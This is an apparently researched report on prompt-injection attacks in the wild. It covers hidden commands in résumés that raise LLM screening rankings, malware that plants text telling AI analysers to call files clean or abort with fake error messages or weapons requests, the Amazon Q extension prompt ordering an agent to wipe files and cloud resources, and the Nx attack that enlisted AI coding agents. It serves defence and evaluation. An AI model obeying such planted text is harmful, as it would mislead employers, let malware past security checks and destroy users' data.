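In laboratory tests, adding a single sentence to a résumé can substantially change a candidate's ranking. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, over 100 rounds. They added either a sentence praising the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate first.

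When all ten candidates had five years' experience, either the praise or the order raised a candidate by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, so the candidate usually finished at or near the top. The praise had little effect on GPT-4o mini, raising the candidate by 0.6 places, while the order raised the candidate by 2.4.

In a second test, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the hidden instruction raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places. If the model otherwise ranked by experience, those candidates would have started in eighth place on average, so the instruction would have moved them to first or second. The paper's summary that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones understates this result, though it fits GPT-4o mini better, where the gain was 2.6 places.

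With DeepSeek-V3.2, the added sentence gave equally experienced candidates less of an advantage as more résumés contained it, and almost none once about 80% did.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks using 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements. Twelve model configurations rated each applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if the rating rose. Hidden instructions succeeded 8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92% of the time against GPT-5 Mini set to minimal reasoning. With GPT-5 Mini set to high reasoning, the success rate fell to 21%.

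Hidden keywords, the most common type of hidden text in real résumés, were less effective, raising the rating 7% to 23% of the time in ten of the twelve configurations. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that applicants favour hidden qualifications because they work more reliably than commands. But the models in this test read the whole profile, without the keyword-matching stage that such text targets.

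Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 pairings. All three rejected 19 of the applicants. The models rated about 5% of these applicants as potential or strong matches without hidden text and 42% when the researchers added it, averaged over all models and types of attack.

In Wirth's small demonstration, a hidden command misled both the standard and reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B. Both versions compared three invented applicants for a data science job and correctly chose the one with a relevant doctorate. After Wirth hid a command in the résumé of a supermarket cashier, both recommended the cashier. The standard version invented technical experience for him, which a recruiter could have checked. The reasoning version argued that a native German speaker would fit in better. Wirth did not repeat the trials, so they show that this can happen but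 not how often.

None of these experiments used an employer's system. The researchers gave the added text directly to the model, skipping the step that sorts a résumé into fields. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many systems discard stray commands at that step. The tests also did not include a recruiter who reads the résumé before deciding, although Kingery says that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Barach's tests with a simulated screener are even less informative, because Barach programmed the screener to obey hidden instructions, which succeeded every time against the undefended version.

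Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked on live hiring systems, because doing so could have hurt real applicants. But one of them, Neil Gong, told Duke that a few years ago such attacks would have been "completely effective". Recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, however, say that the tactic sways neither the software nor the people using it. They may not be in a position to know, since 25% of US recruiters in Greenhouse's survey had no confidence in their AI systems and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritised.

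### Applicants' accounts

Dodds (2025) notes in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* that viral posts and videos have claimed for years that hidden instructions win interviews. The most detailed account comes from a recent graduate who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. She sent her normal résumé to about 60 employers in psychology and got one interview. After adding hidden prompts, she applied for about 30 more jobs, got six interviews and was hired.

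Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. But she was not running an experiment, and the second batch of jobs may have been easier to get, or employers may have been hiring more by then. Nobody knows which of those employers used a language model, or whether any model read the text. People whose results did not change also have less reason to post a video or talk to a reporter, so the public hears mostly about successes.

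Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, told the newspaper that he received five interview invitations within days of posting a résumé with hidden instructions on the job site Indeed. He gave no earlier figure for comparison, and at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the text. A convincing test would compare responses to otherwise identical résumés, with and without hidden text, sent to many similar openings.

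The public evidence shows that people have hidden prompts in résumés, but little else. ManpowerGroup said that some prompts, including an instruction to rank a named candidate first, got past its checks and that staff found them only later. That suggests the text reached the screening system, but the company did not say whether it changed anyone's ranking.

### Deception or self-defence

Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she wants candidates who present themselves honestly. Hiding the text supports her objection, since an applicant who thought it acceptable could leave it visible. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) places hidden keywords and prompts in a grey area between tailoring a résumé, which career coaches recommend, and inventing qualifications. Some candidates argue that hidden keywords are not lies if they relate to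 the job, but that defence does not cover a command to rank the applicant first.

Applicants who defend the practice point to employers' use of AI. "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me," Razak said. Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applicant who copied the trick from TikTok, saw it as a way to get past a machine to a human reviewer. Some recruiters sympathise. In MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), the recruiter blames hiring systems that reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the job.

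Applicants have good reason to distrust AI screening. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) found that 32% of 2,918 candidates worried that AI would fail their applications. Only 21% of the recruiters in Greenhouse's survey were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. When Mu and colleagues compared three models on 463 pairings without hidden text, all three agreed on only 21%. One model rated 80% of the applicants as at least a potential match, while another rated only 20% that highly. An applicant's chances may depend more on which model the employer uses than on the résumé.

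Hidden commands are still an unfair remedy for an unreliable filter, because an applicant who moves up a ranking pushes down others who face the same filter. The experiment by Baxi and colleagues suggests that the benefit would also vanish if everyone did it. Applicants have a weaker excuse than researchers who hid prompts for peer reviewers, because those reviewers were often breaking a ban on AI, while employers are generally open to using it.

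### What employers do when they find it

Almost every week, Park finds hidden text in a résumé and rejects the candidate. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found Oliver's hidden command when he changed all the text in the résumé to black. He phoned Oliver about it, and the conversation was "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Oliver did not get the job. Taylor said some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius and others consider it deceitful.

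Larger companies rely on software to find hidden text. ManpowerGroup keeps updating its checks, and hireEZ has added the detector from the study to its products, along with a second one that compares an image of each page with the extracted text. The second detector wrongly flags fewer résumés but takes about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with just over one second for the first.

Automatic rejection would punish some people who did nothing wrong. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured, about one in seven résumés flagged by the faster detector is a false alarm. Even a correct detection does not prove intent. Tianlong Chen, a co-author of the study, told Duke that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person along with the evidence.

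Telling the model to watch for cheats can also hurt honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues instructed models to reject anyone trying to cheat, attacks succeeded about 10 percentage points less often, but the share of honest applicants accepted fell from 46% to 34%. Barach suggests giving the model only the text visible to a person on the page. This would remove both hidden keywords and hidden commands, and the employer would not have to decide who meant to cheat.

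## Malware that addresses the AI tools analysing it

Security companies receive more files than their staff can read, so some now have a language model take the first look at a suspicious program. Since 2025, researchers have found malware containing text written for these models. The attackers want the model to call the file safe, refuse to examine it, or give up partway through.

### How a language model comes to read malware

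Triage is the quick first sorting of suspicious files into those that look harmless, those that look dangerous and those that need a specialist. Malware often arrives as a compiled program, which is hard to read. Analysts use software to turn it back into something like source code, then work out what each part does, which is slow and tedious.

Language models can do some of the work of analysing malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tools that can sometimes explain a whole program in seconds, and newer ones that let a model operate the analyst's software through MCP. A few of these let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. Check Point Research (2026) offers an optional step in which a model gives readable names to the parts of a recovered program. Companies that check new software packages also pass the code to a model and ask whether it is malicious.

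A computer running a program skips the comments programmers leave in it, and does nothing with a stored sentence unless other code uses it. A model analysing the program may read both and take a sentence the attacker left there as an instruction.

Analysts run suspicious programs in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, to see what the programs do. Many malicious programs already check for signs of a sandbox and hide their harmful behaviour if they find any. Check Point Research expects attackers to develop hundreds of tricks against AI analysis too.

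The possible damage depends on how the model is used. When a scanner checks packages before developers install them, a false all-clear could lead directly to theft. An analyst's assistant usually examines a file that somebody already suspects, so misleading it mainly gives the attacker more time.

### Skynet, an unfinished prototype

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products and shares them with researchers. Check Point Research found that the program, which its author had named Skynet, contained text telling any AI model to forget its earlier instructions, take on an unrelated task and report that it had found no malware.

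The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The test covered only two models from one company, so it provides little evidence about the other tools that analysts were using in 2025. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the malware "naive" in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but he expected attackers' methods to improve.

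Skynet was probably not ready for use against real targets. It checked for sandboxes, tried to read a private key used to log in to other computers, and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. But it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it to an attacker, and it prepared resources that it never used. Check Point Research thought it might be a test or a single component of something larger, and could only guess why the author had included the passage. The upload from the Netherlands does not identify the author, because anyone with a copy of a file can submit it to VirusTotal.

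### Packages and scripts that address code scanners

The next find was in working malware. In late 2025 Koi Security, which sells software for vetting packages, examined an npm package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code but had none of that tool's functions. Its install script collected the passwords and access tokens in the developer's environment and sent them to the attacker. Version 1.2.1 also contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate. No other part of the program used the sentence, so Koi concluded that it was meant for AI scanners.

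Koi's own AI-based scanner flagged the package because of the sentence. Koi had trained it to look for such text, so this result does not show how a scanner without that training would respond. Koi did not report testing any other scanners. It gave no release date for version 1.2.1, so that version could be older than Skynet.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that people had downloaded the package 18,988 times and that it was still available that December. Those downloads are poor evidence that the sentence worked, because the package could stay online for nearly two years without fooling an AI scanner. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious software, had listed the package as malicious since 20 February 2024. According to Koi, npm did not remove it, and the databases did not flag the later versions.

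In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts addressed to its own AI review system. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes one that repeats notices to AI in several languages over thousands of lines. The scripts were real attempts to use the service for proxies in a way that Cloudflare treats as abuse. Proxies relay internet traffic and can hide where it comes from. Cloudflare did not say whether its live system had approved any of the scripts.

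The most aggressive known example appeared in June 2026 in Hades, a wave of a self-spreading campaign that steals developers' credentials. Attackers published malicious versions of real bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main public Python registry. StepSecurity (2026) reported that the malicious file opened with text telling language models to ignore the disguised code below it and certify the package as clean.

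The security company Socket, in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, described the opening text differently, as fake system instructions combined with content meant to trigger a model's safety rules. According to SC Media, this content consisted of requests for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers apparently hoped a model would refuse to process the file before reaching the malware. StepSecurity and Socket may have been describing different parts of the same text, since an attacker could try for both a false verdict and a refusal.

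Hades was clearly built for real targets, but neither company named a scanner that the planted text had fooled. Socket's report shows its own AI scanner correctly identifying a malicious package from the campaign. That package did not include the file with the planted text, so the result doesn't show whether the text would have fooled the scanner.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) offers better evidence that the text was not enough to avoid detection. Endor Labs quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of their publication. The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual tool, which was suspicious regardless of the file's contents.

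### macOS.Gaslight

Later in June 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described a more elaborate attempt in a Mac program. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reports that the program contained 38 fake system messages, formatted to look as if they came from the analyst's own software. The messages falsely reported expired sessions, full disks, memory failures and other errors. A model that accepted them as real might act as though its tools had broken down and abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

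Gaslight was much closer to finished malware than Skynet was. It could steal browser data and a copy of the Mac's password store, give an operator remote control, and disguise itself as an Apple service. It also encrypted its communications and kept the operator's credentials out of its error messages. These features are good evidence that someone built it for real targets.

It is less clear whether anyone used the malware in an attack. Someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal on 22 May, and SentinelLABS noticed it after Apple added a detection rule in early June. The sample lacked the settings an operator would supply, so the researchers examined the code without seeing it in operation. They named no victims.

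SentinelLABS linked Gaslight to North Korea with "high confidence". Apple's detection rule for Gaslight belongs to a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity, and another Apple rule that it associates with North Korea detects a related sample. This evidence is indirect and depends on SentinelLABS having classified the earlier malware correctly.

SentinelLABS did not report testing the 38 messages against any AI tool. It noted that none of VirusTotal's static engines, which examine files without running them, had flagged the sample by 23 June. These engines are conventional detection tools, so their failure to flag it does not show that the messages deceived a model.

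SentinelLABS also listed earlier attempts, including a string in the leaked code of Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the Hades campaign, that was meant to stop Claude Code from analysing the code. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* instead describes such a string in a repository on a GitHub account. OX suspected that the account belonged to the worm's authors but could not show this. If SentinelLABS was referring to the same string, it may not have been part of the malware.

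### Whether a planted text has fooled a deployed scanner

No public report identifies a working scanner that approved or skipped a malicious file because of text planted in it. Koi said it did not know whether the technique had fooled any security tool. The npm package would have stolen credentials with or without the sentence addressed to AI.

The closest thing to a success involved an ordinary chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that when a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the Hades file, a notice appeared that the chat had paused. Tom's Hardware called the test "by no means scientific" and thought companies would configure dedicated scanners more carefully.

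The anecdote makes it plausible that forbidden content can interrupt an analysis. It does not support the article's further suggestion that a developer doing a quick check might be told the package was safe, because the user saw a pause, which is a reason to look more closely.

Later accounts presented the evidence as stronger than it was. Report.az's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026) cited Tom's Hardware but attributed the result to researchers' testing. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, says that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis. SentinelLABS had reported only that the malware's author designed it to do so. The OECD summary is labelled as AI-generated.

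Technical reports can give the same impression. *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), from the network security vendor Zscaler, lists a "false-clean verdict" as "observed" in the Hades file. Zscaler relied on StepSecurity's description of what the text requested and did not identify a scanner that had returned such a verdict.

### Why successes may stay hidden

The lack of a known success is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can publish only the samples that somebody notices. If ten malicious packages contained text for AI scanners and one got past every check, researchers could publish nine reports of failures without knowing about the tenth. A security company that later discovered its scanner had approved the tenth would have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

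This bias has limits. A package that gets past a scanner still has to steal something, and the theft may lead investigators back to the file. Another company's scanner may also catch it. But investigators would still need the first scanner's records to show that the text had changed the scan result.

Public malware collections have a different bias, towards samples that never threatened anyone. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected computers. The other 97% included research code, files used to test defences and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

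Those figures do not measure how often text aimed at AI scanners works. Unit 42 looked mainly at malware that used AI or borrowed its branding, and its records from customers' computers ended in June 2025, before researchers had reported the Koi package, Hades or Gaslight. It also started with files that someone had already collected, so the 405 could not include malware that everyone had missed.

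A controlled test can avoid these biases, because the researchers know which files are malicious and can count those a model misses. After finding the scripts on its network, Cloudflare added similar notices to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and had seven models review them, in a study totalling 18,400 requests. The notices led some models to miss scripts they would otherwise have caught, but heavy use of them often made models more suspicious. Cloudflare concluded that for most leading models such text worked "more as a detection fingerprint than a successful bypass".

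This is the best evidence that text planted in code can change a security verdict. But Cloudflare did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Its researchers also inserted the notices with a script and acknowledged that real attackers might be subtler.

Large technology companies can see attacks that outsiders cannot, so a statement from Amazon could have helped to fill the gap. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) says that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems" and writing malware "for AI reviewers to approve". MeriTalk dates the announcement to 29 July. Amazon amended it on 11 August only to clarify how the attackers gained access to certain packages.

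Amazon gave no sample, affected scanner or victim to support the warning. When discussing text aimed specifically at AI scanners, it made a forecast, writing that "we expect" attackers to put more of it in malicious packages. Koi, StepSecurity and Socket had already published real examples. The announcement's main finding, made with medium confidence, is that one North Korean group compromised four npm packages. Amazon did not say that this group had planted text for AI reviewers.

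### When the text gives the malware away

Text addressed to an AI scanner can also expose the malware that contains it. Koi found its package this way, and the repeated notices made one of Cloudflare's scripts stand out during routine analysis. An honest programmer has little reason to tell a security tool that the code is safe, so such a sentence may give defenders something easy to search for.

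The sentence does not prove malice, though, because developers of AI products routinely write instructions for models, and security researchers keep examples of attacks in their test files. Cloudflare recommends comparing any claim of safety with what the program does, partly to avoid flagging legitimate AI software for having overzealous documentation.

The text also exposes malware only if someone is looking for it. Gaslight's 38 messages did not lead VirusTotal's static engines to flag it. A comment takes the attacker almost no effort to add and does not affect how the malware runs. Even a short delay could help the attacker in a campaign like Hades, where Endor Labs took only half an hour to quarantine the packages.

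Conventional detection still works against these programs. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) repeated Socket's point that the Hades text is no "magical bypass" of methods such as searching for known patterns or watching for suspicious behaviour. The text mainly threatens systems that let a language model decide alone.

Cloudflare advises removing comments before a model reads the code. That would have removed the Hades text, but not the messages in Skynet, Gaslight and the npm package, which were stored as data inside the program. SentinelLABS recommends that analysts treat everything in a sample as hostile and be ready to withhold some of it from the model. Zscaler says that if a refusal or crash leaves a scanner without a verdict, the file should be sent for further examination and never let through.

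## The tampered Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes a coding agent called Amazon Q Developer. Programmers can use it through an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to the extension for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and AWS shipped the altered extension in an official release. The instruction was meant to make an AI tool on the victim's own computer do the damage, whereas the text in the malware samples was meant to hide a theft that ordinary code would carry out.

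404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the tampering on 23 July. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs, but that figure covers every version since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* reports that Amazon has not disclosed how many people downloaded the tampered version, and cites an estimate of tens of thousands from unnamed researchers.

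### The sequence of events

The best timeline comes from Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He used GH Archive, which logs public activity on GitHub and keeps its record after users delete the originals. He posted the timeline on his blog, mbgsec (2025), and asked readers to correct it. Zenity Labs republished it as *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The dates of the bulletins below come from AWS.

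| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | A GitHub user called lkmanka58 posts a complaint that Amazon Q is deceptive and useless, and calls for a boycott |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The same account commits (saves to the project) a file containing the destructive instruction |
| 13 July, 20:30 | A second commit changes the script that packages releases, so that it will fetch the file |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
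| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the malicious code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (the evening of 23 July, Pacific time) |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes a revised bulletin and a second one about its build service |

Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that it released the clean version the next day, but the GitHub records show the clean version four days before the story. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also says that on 18 July AWS seems to have removed the prompt and changed its rules for outside contributions. Three people reviewed the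 change that removed the code, which Bargury found unusual for the project.

AWS therefore almost certainly knew about the problem by 18 July, but made no public announcement until after 404 Media's story. The AWS bulletin gives 23 July as its publication date, and SC Media reported that it appeared that evening. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) dates the bulletin to 19 July, which would mean that AWS warned customers before the press did, but AWSInsider may have confused the bulletin with the release of version 1.85.0.

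GitHub timestamps suggest that version 1.84.0 was the latest for about 31 hours. Lazzaro (*AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, 2025) and others say two days, which could still be right if the marketplace updated later than GitHub.

### How an outsider's code got into the release

The extension's code is public, and anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. AWS used its CodeBuild service to build proposed changes automatically. Building a program involves running some of its code, so a stranger could submit a pull request and have its code run on AWS's build system before anyone had approved it.

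That system held an access token for the project's GitHub repository in its memory. AWS (2025) says that the intruder used a pull request to extract the token. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped", meaning it had too many permissions. The token allowed direct changes to the extension's code, and AWS's release process automatically included the intruder's change. The intruder also obtained the token for a second AWS project, a toolkit for programmers using Microsoft's .NET.

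The intruder tried to avoid notice. The packaging script fetched the instruction only when it built the public release, so test builds would not contain it. The commit that changed the script copied the message and date of another contributor's harmless commit. Bargury told The Stack, for its article *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, that the intruder had also waited until a Sunday to act.

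Early commentary blamed a human reviewer, a simpler explanation than AWS's, in which no reviewer needed to approve anything. The intruder told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request in late June from an account with no special access and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) reported that Amazon had approved this request without spotting the malicious commands. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, also wrote that Amazon had merged it.

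AWS's version is more convincing. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the weakness in CodeBuild and demonstrated how to exploit it. Bargury had suspected the same route before AWS confirmed it. AWS also blames its own build service and its own permissions mistake, which is embarrassing for the company. The intruder's remark about credentials fits a stolen token at least as well as an approved pull request.

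The pull request that exposed the token is still missing from the public record. Bargury found no activity by lkmanka58 in the project during June, and his follow-up post (mbgsec, 2025) reports no deleted pull requests from that month. The intruder may have used another account or given the wrong date; SC Media dates the request to 13 July. Bargury did find that on 13 June lkmanka58 created a separate repository with code that tried to use an AWS role named after CodeWhisperer, as the assistant was formerly called. This could have been early preparation or an ordinary attempt to use the product.

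### What the instruction asked for

The added code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line tool when the extension launched, with approval requests turned off, and give it the instruction. The instruction told the assistant to delete files, starting with the user's home directory, and then to find the user's AWS credentials and use them to delete servers, stored data and user accounts in the cloud. It also told the assistant to log the deletions on the same computer.

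Unlike most indirect prompt injections, this text would have reached the assistant as though the user had typed it, so telling the model to distrust outside material would probably not have helped.

The intruder also did not need AI to do harm. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports the intruder's claim that the same access would have let them run deletion commands directly, install a program that steals information, or keep lasting access to users' machines. AWS's admission about the token makes this plausible, because someone who could add code that starts an AI tool could have added other code. Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He considered it an ordinary supply-chain attack made possible by a leaked credential.

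### Whether the code ran

AWS's description of the incident changed over two days. In its first bulletin, AWS (2025) said someone had attempted an unapproved change, which had not affected any end users. In a second version, which AWSInsider quotes, AWS acknowledged the commit but said it was incorrectly formatted and would not have worked. In the 25 July version, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers but said a syntax error had prevented the code from running or changing any customer's systems.

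Several reports nevertheless say the code ran. Toulas mentions unnamed people who saw it run without causing harm, and The Stack says the faulty prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints". Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, says the attack failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". None of these reports identifies an affected computer or includes a log from one.

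Amazon's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database largely resolves the conflict. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) says the added code runs when the extension launches, but the syntax error stops it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line tool. The intruder's code therefore ran on users' computers, as Wiz says, but the instruction apparently never reached the AI system. AWS's statement that the code failed to execute is misleading unless it refers only to the call to the command-line tool.

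Amazon rated the severity 5.1 out of 10, which reflects what the code could do with the error in it. The rating doesn't account for what the intruder could have done with the stolen token.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check that AWS released the instruction in version 1.84.0. The AI Incident Database points to an archived copy of the release, and AWS published a digital fingerprint that people can use to confirm they have the same file. 404 Media found the instruction in that version, and Bargury found the malicious commit by comparing the release with the previous one. *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), from the security company JFrog, also describes what the added code was designed to do.

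Outsiders can check the syntax error in the same way, which weakens the most forceful objection to AWS's account. Quinn argued that AWS could not know whether customers had lost anything, because the log of deletions would have been on their computers, where AWS could not look. This was a fair response to AWS's first statement, which gave no reason for its confidence, but Quinn was writing on the day of 404 Media's story, before AWS had explained the error. A broken command, unlike a language model, should behave the same way every time. If AWS has described the error correctly, it can rule out deletions by the assistant without searching customers' machines.

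Other parts of the account still depend on AWS, because only AWS and GitHub are likely to have full records of how the intruder used the stolen tokens. Bargury asked AWS when the theft happened, what permissions the token had, which other repositories were vulnerable and for how long. He also asked how AWS had found the intrusion, so that others could run the same searches. He told The Stack that, according to his research, the weakness affected more than the two repositories AWS had named. Bargury's company benefits from concern about AI agents, but his questions are reasonable after the theft of a token that could change AWS's software.

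By 26 July the lkmanka58 account and its repositories were gone, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the intruder's activity. The deletions make AWS's version of events harder to check, though a company may have good reason to remove malicious material.

AWS also gave users inconsistent advice. A spokesperson told reporters that customers could install the new version "as an added precaution", but in its bulletin AWS told them to remove every copy of 1.84.0. AWS's first repair to CodeBuild was incomplete. In August, Wiz found that the new protection for tokens in memory did not cover one of the programs that held them.

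### A warning or a failed attack

The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" security theater, meaning measures that look protective but do little. They said they deliberately made the wiper defective as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if this was a test of openness, AWS failed it.

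Some evidence fits the intruder's story. The intruder had used the lkmanka58 account to complain about Amazon Q roughly twelve hours before planting the instruction, and there is no known sign that they tried to make money. Someone who could steal a token and disguise a commit could presumably also have written a command that worked. The Stack considered the error "likely intentional".

But skilled programmers make typing mistakes, and the intruder gave this explanation after the code had failed, when it was easy to claim the failure was planned. A harmless message would have exposed the same weakness without putting anyone's files at risk. The code alone does not show whether the error was deliberate.

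### Whether to count it

The intruder planted the instruction and AWS delivered it to users, but no data is known to have been lost. According to Amazon, no assistant read the instruction, so the incident does not show whether Amazon Q would have followed it or refused.

The incident still belongs in a count of attacks in the wild. The intruder had no permission to change the extension, and the people who installed it had not agreed to take part in a test, so it was not a proof of concept even if the intruder sincerely meant it as a warning. Leaving it out because it failed would also hide that the code passed through AWS's release process and ran on users' computers, and that none of Amazon's defences is known to have stopped it before the syntax error did. The later Amazon Q flaws that Wiz reported, covered in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, belong with the proofs of concept.

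This incident should not be counted as a successful manipulation of an AI system or as an attack that destroyed data. Catalogue entries can obscure this. PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q*, which reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, states that the extension deployed an agent with the malicious prompt, although Amazon says the call to the agent failed. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated entry, reports that no damage occurred but classifies the case as an incident because of the risk. That classification is defensible, but the entry also attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards", when the only known obstacle was an error in the intruder's own code.

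## The Nx attack that enlisted developers' AI tools, August 2025

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects, mostly in JavaScript. On 26 August 2025, a month after the Amazon Q incident, attackers published tampered versions of it on npm. These ran a script that stole developers' passwords and access tokens and tried to make AI coding agents on the same computers search for more. Researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after the name the script gave to the GitHub repositories where it put the stolen data.

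Hundreds of AI tools received the instruction in the Nx packages, and some followed it, whereas the Amazon Q intruder's instruction apparently never reached an AI system. The Nx script published the data it stole on GitHub, so several security companies could examine it, and outsiders can estimate how much of the damage the AI tools caused.

### How a pull request title gave away the publishing token

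The break-in at Nx exploited a flaw in a build workflow and did not depend on AI. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the Nx team's advisory, which traces the theft to this workflow, added on 21 August. The workflow checked that the titles of pull requests followed the project's format, but if a title contained commands, the build system would run them. Anyone could therefore run commands on the build system by opening a pull request with commands in its title.

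The workflow had no access to the token for publishing to npm, but its other permissions were too broad. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's review of the incident, Strumpflohner explains that it ran with the project's permissions rather than an outsider's. Those permissions included changing the project's code. GitHub had stopped granting them to new projects by default in February 2023 but had not changed the settings of existing projects. A second Nx workflow did have the npm token, and other software could start it.

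About six hours after the team added the flawed workflow, a post on X pointed out the problem. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main version of the code within half an hour. It also turned on an automatic code scanner, which found nothing critical. But older branches, which are parallel copies of the code, still contained the workflow, and a pull request aimed at one of them would run it.

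On 24 August an attacker apparently used commands in a pull request title to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent Nx's npm token to an outside address. The attacker then deleted the traces, and the Nx team found evidence of the attack in its logs only after the malicious packages had appeared.

This account is credible because it embarrasses Nx and because the team reproduced the attack on 27 August. Some steps are still inferences. The attacker's pull request no longer exists, and Nx writes "we believe" in the advisory when describing how the attacker used the old branch and obtained the token.

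### Four hours on npm

The attackers published the first malicious version at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August. Over about two hours, they released 19 versions of eight packages. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 pm, but the Nx team didn't notice until 9:58 pm. npm removed the tampered versions of the main package at 10:44 pm.

In *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Kurmi (2025) says the attack lasted about five hours and 20 minutes, counting until Nx blocked the attackers from publishing. Two of the minor packages stayed on npm until 6:20 the next morning.

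Recent genuine releases of Nx carried a signed record of the system that had built them. The malicious ones lacked it, so the team could tell that they had not come from its normal release process. The record did not protect users, because npm installs packages even if they lack one.

Kurmi reports four million downloads of Nx a week and Strumpflohner reports about six million installs, but neither figure is a count of victims. Some victims did not use Nx in their projects but had an editor extension called Nx Console, which fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number. For them, opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the security company's first report on the attack, also found cases of the malware running in automated build systems.

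### Two ways of finding secrets

The install script ran on Macs and Linux computers and exited on Windows. It looked for secrets in two ways, and much of the confusion about the attack comes from treating them as a single method.

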